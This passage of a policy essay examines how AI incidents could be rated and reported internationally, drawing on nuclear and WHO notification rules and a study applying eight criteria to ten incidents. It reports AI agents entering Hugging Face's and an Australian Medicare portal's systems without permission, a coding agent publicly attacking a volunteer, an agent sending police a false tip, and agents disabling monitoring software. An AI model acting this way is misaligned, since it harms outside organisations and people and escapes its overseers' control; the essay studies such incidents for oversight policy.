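DORA also requires firms to add together incidents with the same root cause. Under California's law, the $1 billion has to come from a single incident, so a flaw that cost a thousand companies $2 million each, or $2 billion in total, might never count.

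AI developers could quickly report some similar measures, such as how many outside organisations an agent entered and how many hours it spent there. But unlike a bank, which knows who its customers are, a developer often doesn't know whom its agents have affected. OpenAI didn't know in the first days after the break-in.

### When countries have to warn each other

A reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986. The Soviet Union said nothing publicly until 28 April, after workers at Sweden's Forsmark plant had set off radiation alarms. KQED describes a similar order of events in July 2026, when Hugging Face detected and stopped an intrusion days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own testing.

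Countries adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident five months after Chernobyl. It applies when an accident releases, or is likely to release, radioactive material that could cross a border and affect another country's safety. The country where the accident happens must immediately tell the countries at risk, directly or through the IAEA, the time, place and nature of the accident, and then keep supplying information. Each country must also name a contact point that is always available.

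Under the convention, officials have to judge whether an accident could matter abroad, which they can do before they know how bad it is. The convention sets no numerical threshold for deaths, doses or the size of a release. Countries have used INES alongside the convention for decades, but INES ratings don't determine who gets a warning.

The World Health Organization's International Health Regulations contain a more structured test. Some diseases require notification every time, even if there is only one case. They are smallpox, polio caused by the wild virus, SARS, and human influenza of a new subtype. For other events, officials answer four questions:

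1. Is the impact on public health serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk that it will spread to other countries?
4. Is there a significant risk of restrictions on international travel or trade?

Two yeses are enough. The country then has 24 hours to notify the WHO, which decides whether to declare an international emergency.

By analogy, the break-in at Hugging Face would probably have met this test. It was unexpected, and it could have spread, because the agents had also used accounts on four other services and people all over the world download software from Hugging Face. Officials could have answered both questions in the first few days without knowing how much damage the agents had done.

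The WHO can also act on reports from other sources, such as the press, and ask a country to verify them, so a country gains less by staying silent. The IAEA has no comparable power over INES ratings.

### Eight criteria and ten incidents

Gomez and colleagues used these precedents to design a test for whether an AI incident needs an international response. They collected 27 possible criteria from AI laws, incident databases and other industries, and reduced them to eight.

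| Criterion | What assessors ask |
|---|---|
| 1. Causation | Did AI help to cause the incident? |
| 2. Scope | Do existing rules exclude it, for example because it was military? |
| 3. Immediate escalation | Did AI help someone make a weapon of mass destruction, did a model's weights leave the developer's hands, or did the developer lose control? |
| 4. Pattern | Does it share a root cause with other incidents? If so, assess them together. |
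| 5. Harm | What kind of harm occurred, and did it reach Level 4 or 5 of the MIT harm levels? |
| 6. Spread | Do countries need to work together to contain it? |
| 7. Irreversibility | Will permanent damage in one country affect others? |
| 8. Near miss | Did a narrowly averted incident reveal a weakness that exists elsewhere? |

Assessors work through the criteria in order and reach one of three outcomes. "Escalate" means countries need to coordinate. Any condition in criterion 3 is enough for this, even if nobody has been harmed, much as one case of smallpox is enough for the WHO. Severe harm that is spreading across borders is also enough. "Alert" means governments should share information or offer help. "Discard" means no international response is necessary.

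The list leaves out intention. Gomez and colleagues argue that assessors can rarely establish it in the first days and don't need to, since the WHO's rules apply whether an outbreak is natural or deliberate.

They then applied the criteria to ten incidents.

| Incident | Outcome |
|---|---|
| A Chinese-linked group used Claude Code to spy on critical infrastructure in several countries | Escalate |
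| Users of the Grok chatbot made sexualised fake images of real people, including children | Escalate |
| Researchers found an exposed database with about 1.5 million access keys for AI agents | Alert |
| Chatbot users showed signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts | Escalate |
| A coding agent publicly attacked a volunteer who had rejected its work | Alert |
| Indian authorities stopped an alleged plot to use the poison ricin | Discard |
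| An army reportedly used AI to identify targets | Discard |
| OpenAI allegedly failed to warn police about a user who later carried out a school shooting | Discard |
| Russian military intelligence funded campaigns of AI-generated fake news | Escalate |
| A Russian network seeded AI training data with propaganda | Escalate |

They excluded the ricin plot because nobody had confirmed that AI was involved, the military case because it was out of scope, and the shooting because AI had not caused it. Excluding the shooting is debatable. Nobody claims that the chatbot led the user to kill, but reporting rules are meant to prevent companies from detecting a threat and telling nobody.

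The test worked reliably for incidents that had a definite start, were severe in themselves and in which assessors could identify AI's role. But some outcomes seem to depend on interpretation. The spying campaign triggered immediate escalation, although people directed it and it doesn't obviously match any of the conditions in criterion 3. The coding agent case triggered only an alert, although the study classifies it as loss of control and it received the Loss of Control Observatory's highest score.

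The study also gives two accounts of the fake images and the chatbot users, and they are hard to reconcile. In one, the combined harm reached Level 4 or above and triggered escalation. In the other, neither case got above Level 3 for any kind of harm, because the MIT levels don't describe emotional dependence or lost dignity well. If the second account is right, neither case would have been escalated under a strict reading of the criteria.

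Ten incidents are a small sample, and the people who designed the criteria also applied them. They acknowledge that other assessors might decide differently. One next step would be to give the same case files to officials in several countries and measure how often they agree.

The study predates the break-in at Hugging Face. Criterion 3 would probably have triggered immediate escalation, because OpenAI's agents were attacking another company without OpenAI's knowledge. That may be too strong a response to an attack that ended within days and was carried out by one American company's agents against another American company. But California's law didn't even require a confidential report.

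### Four ways to miss an incident

Gomez and colleagues use their ten cases to explain why current laws are likely to miss incidents. Many rules require a report only after harm is confirmed, even when the harm would come later and somewhere else. For example, California law requires a developer to report the theft of a model's weights only after a death or an injury, but a developer that notices the theft has no way of knowing whether the thief hurts anyone. (Gomez and colleagues quote wording that also covers property damage, but it comes from a separate section on whistleblowers.) They would require an early report when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely, and nobody can see both the original event and its consequences. Of the triggers they examined, only California's rule on deception does not require confirmed harm.

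Rules that assess each incident separately miss harm that adds up across many incidents. At the peak, Grok users were making about 6,700 fake images an hour, but one image might rate only Level 2 or 3. DORA's rule for grouping incidents with a shared root cause would help, although applying it across several AI companies would require them to share data.

Some legal thresholds are too hard to apply under pressure. A company can't easily decide within days whether a chatbot's answers infringed EU laws on fundamental rights, because there are many such laws and few describe anything that would show up in the company's data. Gomez and Machado, in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response*, suggest agreeing on measurable substitutes for such thresholds before an incident happens. A precise threshold, such as 50 casualties, avoids this problem but excludes every incident below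 it.

The last cause is the hardest to fix. Some harms, which Gomez and colleagues call "standing conditions", have no beginning, no end and no single event that anyone could report. For example, OpenAI disclosed that about 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users, or roughly 500,000 people, showed signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. Because these users are spread across the world, a rule about harm in several countries would be triggered every week, and officials would soon stop paying attention. Without such a rule, nobody would have to report this kind of harm.

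Banks have a similar problem with fraud, which never stops, so they set a normal level of losses and raise an alarm when losses exceed it. Gomez and colleagues propose the same approach for AI. A rule could, for example, require a company to report a rise from 0.07 to 0.08 per cent, which would mean about 70,000 more people a week.

This depends on companies measuring the same thing. OpenAI counts risk factors for psychosis, while Anthropic measures "disempowerment potential", and nobody can compare the two. An increase might also only reflect better detection. A company whose normal rate of harm was already too high could continue at that rate indefinitely without setting off an alarm, so someone other than the company would have to set the baseline.

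### Incidents that victims hear about months later

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a portal for data from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not hear about it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

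The police in Philadelphia also objected to the delay in detecting and reporting the false tip that Claude Haiku 4.5 had sent to their website on unsolved murders. They had marked the tip as spam, so it did little damage, but Fortune reported that they called the delay "unacceptable".

Both incidents would rate near the bottom of a scale based on harm. The victims were angry because they had spent months unable to check their own systems or warn anyone else. A low severity rating is therefore a poor reason to delay telling the victim, especially since the victim may be the only one who can find out how much harm the incident caused.

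A deadline would not necessarily have helped in Philadelphia, because most of the delay came before any legal deadline would have started to run. Anthropic took about two months to discover the false tip, then told the police within a few weeks at most. Neither California's rules nor the EU code lists the date of discovery among the required contents of a report. If reports gave the date of the incident, the date the company discovered it and the date it told the victim, regulators could tell poor monitoring from concealment.

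### Who could assign the rating?

Developers have the best evidence about what their agents did. They hold the logs and any reasoning the agents wrote down, and they can start reading within hours. They also have the most to lose from a high rating, which could bring lawsuits, new rules and bad publicity. Gomez and colleagues argue for mandatory reporting because the companies best placed to spot a hazard have the least incentive to report it.

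Companies sometimes report against their own interests. Anthropic searched its old test runs after OpenAI's announcement and published what it found. The EU has tried to make reporting less risky. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, from act legal, explains that a report does not count as an admission of wrongdoing, but doubts whether this will hold in practice. Voluntary reporting also makes comparisons unfair, because a company that reports everything will seem to have the worst safety record.

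Developers also can't see every incident. Anyone can run an open-weight model on their own computers, and its developer may never learn what it did there. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) therefore want reports from everyone in the supply chain, including the companies that build and run agents. They add that New York's law gives some of these companies a reason to avoid reporting, and they call for strong standards on conflicts of interest.

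A national institute, such as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), has staff who can read an agent's transcripts and recognise an unusual attack. It would also be less worried about a developer's share price. But AISI would have had to rate its own incident in July 2026, when its agents took unsanctioned actions. It published a frank report, but a less confident institute might not have.

Governments have other reasons to give incidents low ratings. A country with a large AI industry may want to protect it, and may be stricter with foreign models. Governments may also lack the staff to rate incidents. The Institute for Security and Technology discusses a plan in which CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, would evaluate models before release, but developers could release a model anyway if CAISI missed the deadline. A testing centre with too few staff to evaluate new models on time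 would probably also struggle to rate thousands of incidents.

The OECD already has definitions and a public database of AI incidents, and it doesn't sell AI. But its monitor relies on news reports, which are least likely to cover incidents that companies have kept to themselves. The OECD can't demand a company's logs, and China is not a member. It could more easily maintain the scale's criteria and publish worked examples than investigate individual incidents.

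A new international body would have the right to see evidence only if governments granted it. Otherwise, it would depend on cooperation. The Cyber Monitoring Centre manages without legal powers because it can estimate a company's losses from the outside, but nobody can reconstruct an agent's reasoning that way. Even the independent investigators of the Hugging Face break-in depended on an agreement with OpenAI that limited the scope of their investigation.

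| Who rates | Evidence available | Reasons to rate low |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | Full records of the agent, but little about harm elsewhere | Lawsuits, regulation and reputation |
| A national institute | Whatever the law or the developer allows | Protecting national companies or its own record |
| The OECD | News and reports from governments | Few, apart from pressure from member countries |
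| A new international body | Depends on the powers that governments grant it | Few at first, but it may need companies' goodwill |

The bodies with the most evidence have the strongest reasons to give low ratings, so it makes sense to divide the work. European airlines already classify their own incidents, and national authorities can amend the result. Similarly, a developer could propose a rating within days and hand over the records behind it, and a national institute could confirm or change the rating. An international panel could re-rate a random sample each year to check whether countries were applying the levels consistently. If an institute's own agents caused the incident, another country's institute could take over.

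The victim should be able to submit evidence too. Hugging Face supplied the record of 17,600 actions and OpenAI held the agents' messages, but neither would have been enough alone to rate the break-in. Anyone can already report an incident through the portal run by California's emergency office, Cal OES, but the law requires the office to review only developers' reports.

### What should a rating set in motion?

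Under current laws, an incident mostly triggers a report. In the EU, the company must also investigate, and the authorities must act within a week. California's emergency office must review the report and may pass it on to other parts of government.

A high rating could even require a company to stop using a model, as OpenAI's own policy does when a model reaches its "Critical" level. But the more severe the consequences for a company, the harder it will fight over the wording. The dispute over whether the model behind the break-in had reached "Critical" was largely about such wording.

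Speed is another reason not to attach emergency powers to a severity rating. An agent that is still attacking other companies has to be stopped before anyone knows how serious the incident will be. The nuclear and health rules deal with this by requiring a warning for certain kinds of event, whatever their severity. An equivalent list for AI could include an agent entering another organisation's systems without permission, an agent disabling the software that monitors it, and a model's weights leaving the developer's control. Staff could recognise each of these on the first day. The list would produce some false alarms, but they would do little harm if each required only a phone call to the victim and a short notice to the authorities.

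The rating could come later and determine how much attention the incident gets. A low rating might lead to an entry in a database, a middle one to an investigation by the national institute, and a high one to an independent inquiry with a public report. Arnold and Llerena argue that the Hugging Face break-in showed a need for better rules on sharing information. A public report would help other developers, whose tests may have the same weaknesses. Aviation authorities usually keep such inquiries separate from punishment so that people will report near misses. An AI regulator could still fine a company for hiding an incident, as New York will be able to do from January.

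### Paris and the United Nations

On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web reported, in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*, that the signatories promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". The declaration sets no deadlines and no common limits on risk, so signatories will probably decide for themselves which incidents are serious enough to share.

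The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. OpenAI and Anthropic can share alerts without their government's signature, and together they were responsible for most of the incidents that became public in the summer of 2026. But a scale that left out Google, Meta and every Chinese developer would hardly be international. Chinese companies also make the best open-weight models, and developers are least able to see incidents involving models of that kind.

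Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight, within a year (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*). Experts created INES in about a year, but it was voluntary and drew on existing national scales. The nuclear notification convention took five months and the Soviet Union signed it, but by then radiation from Chernobyl had already crossed much of Europe.
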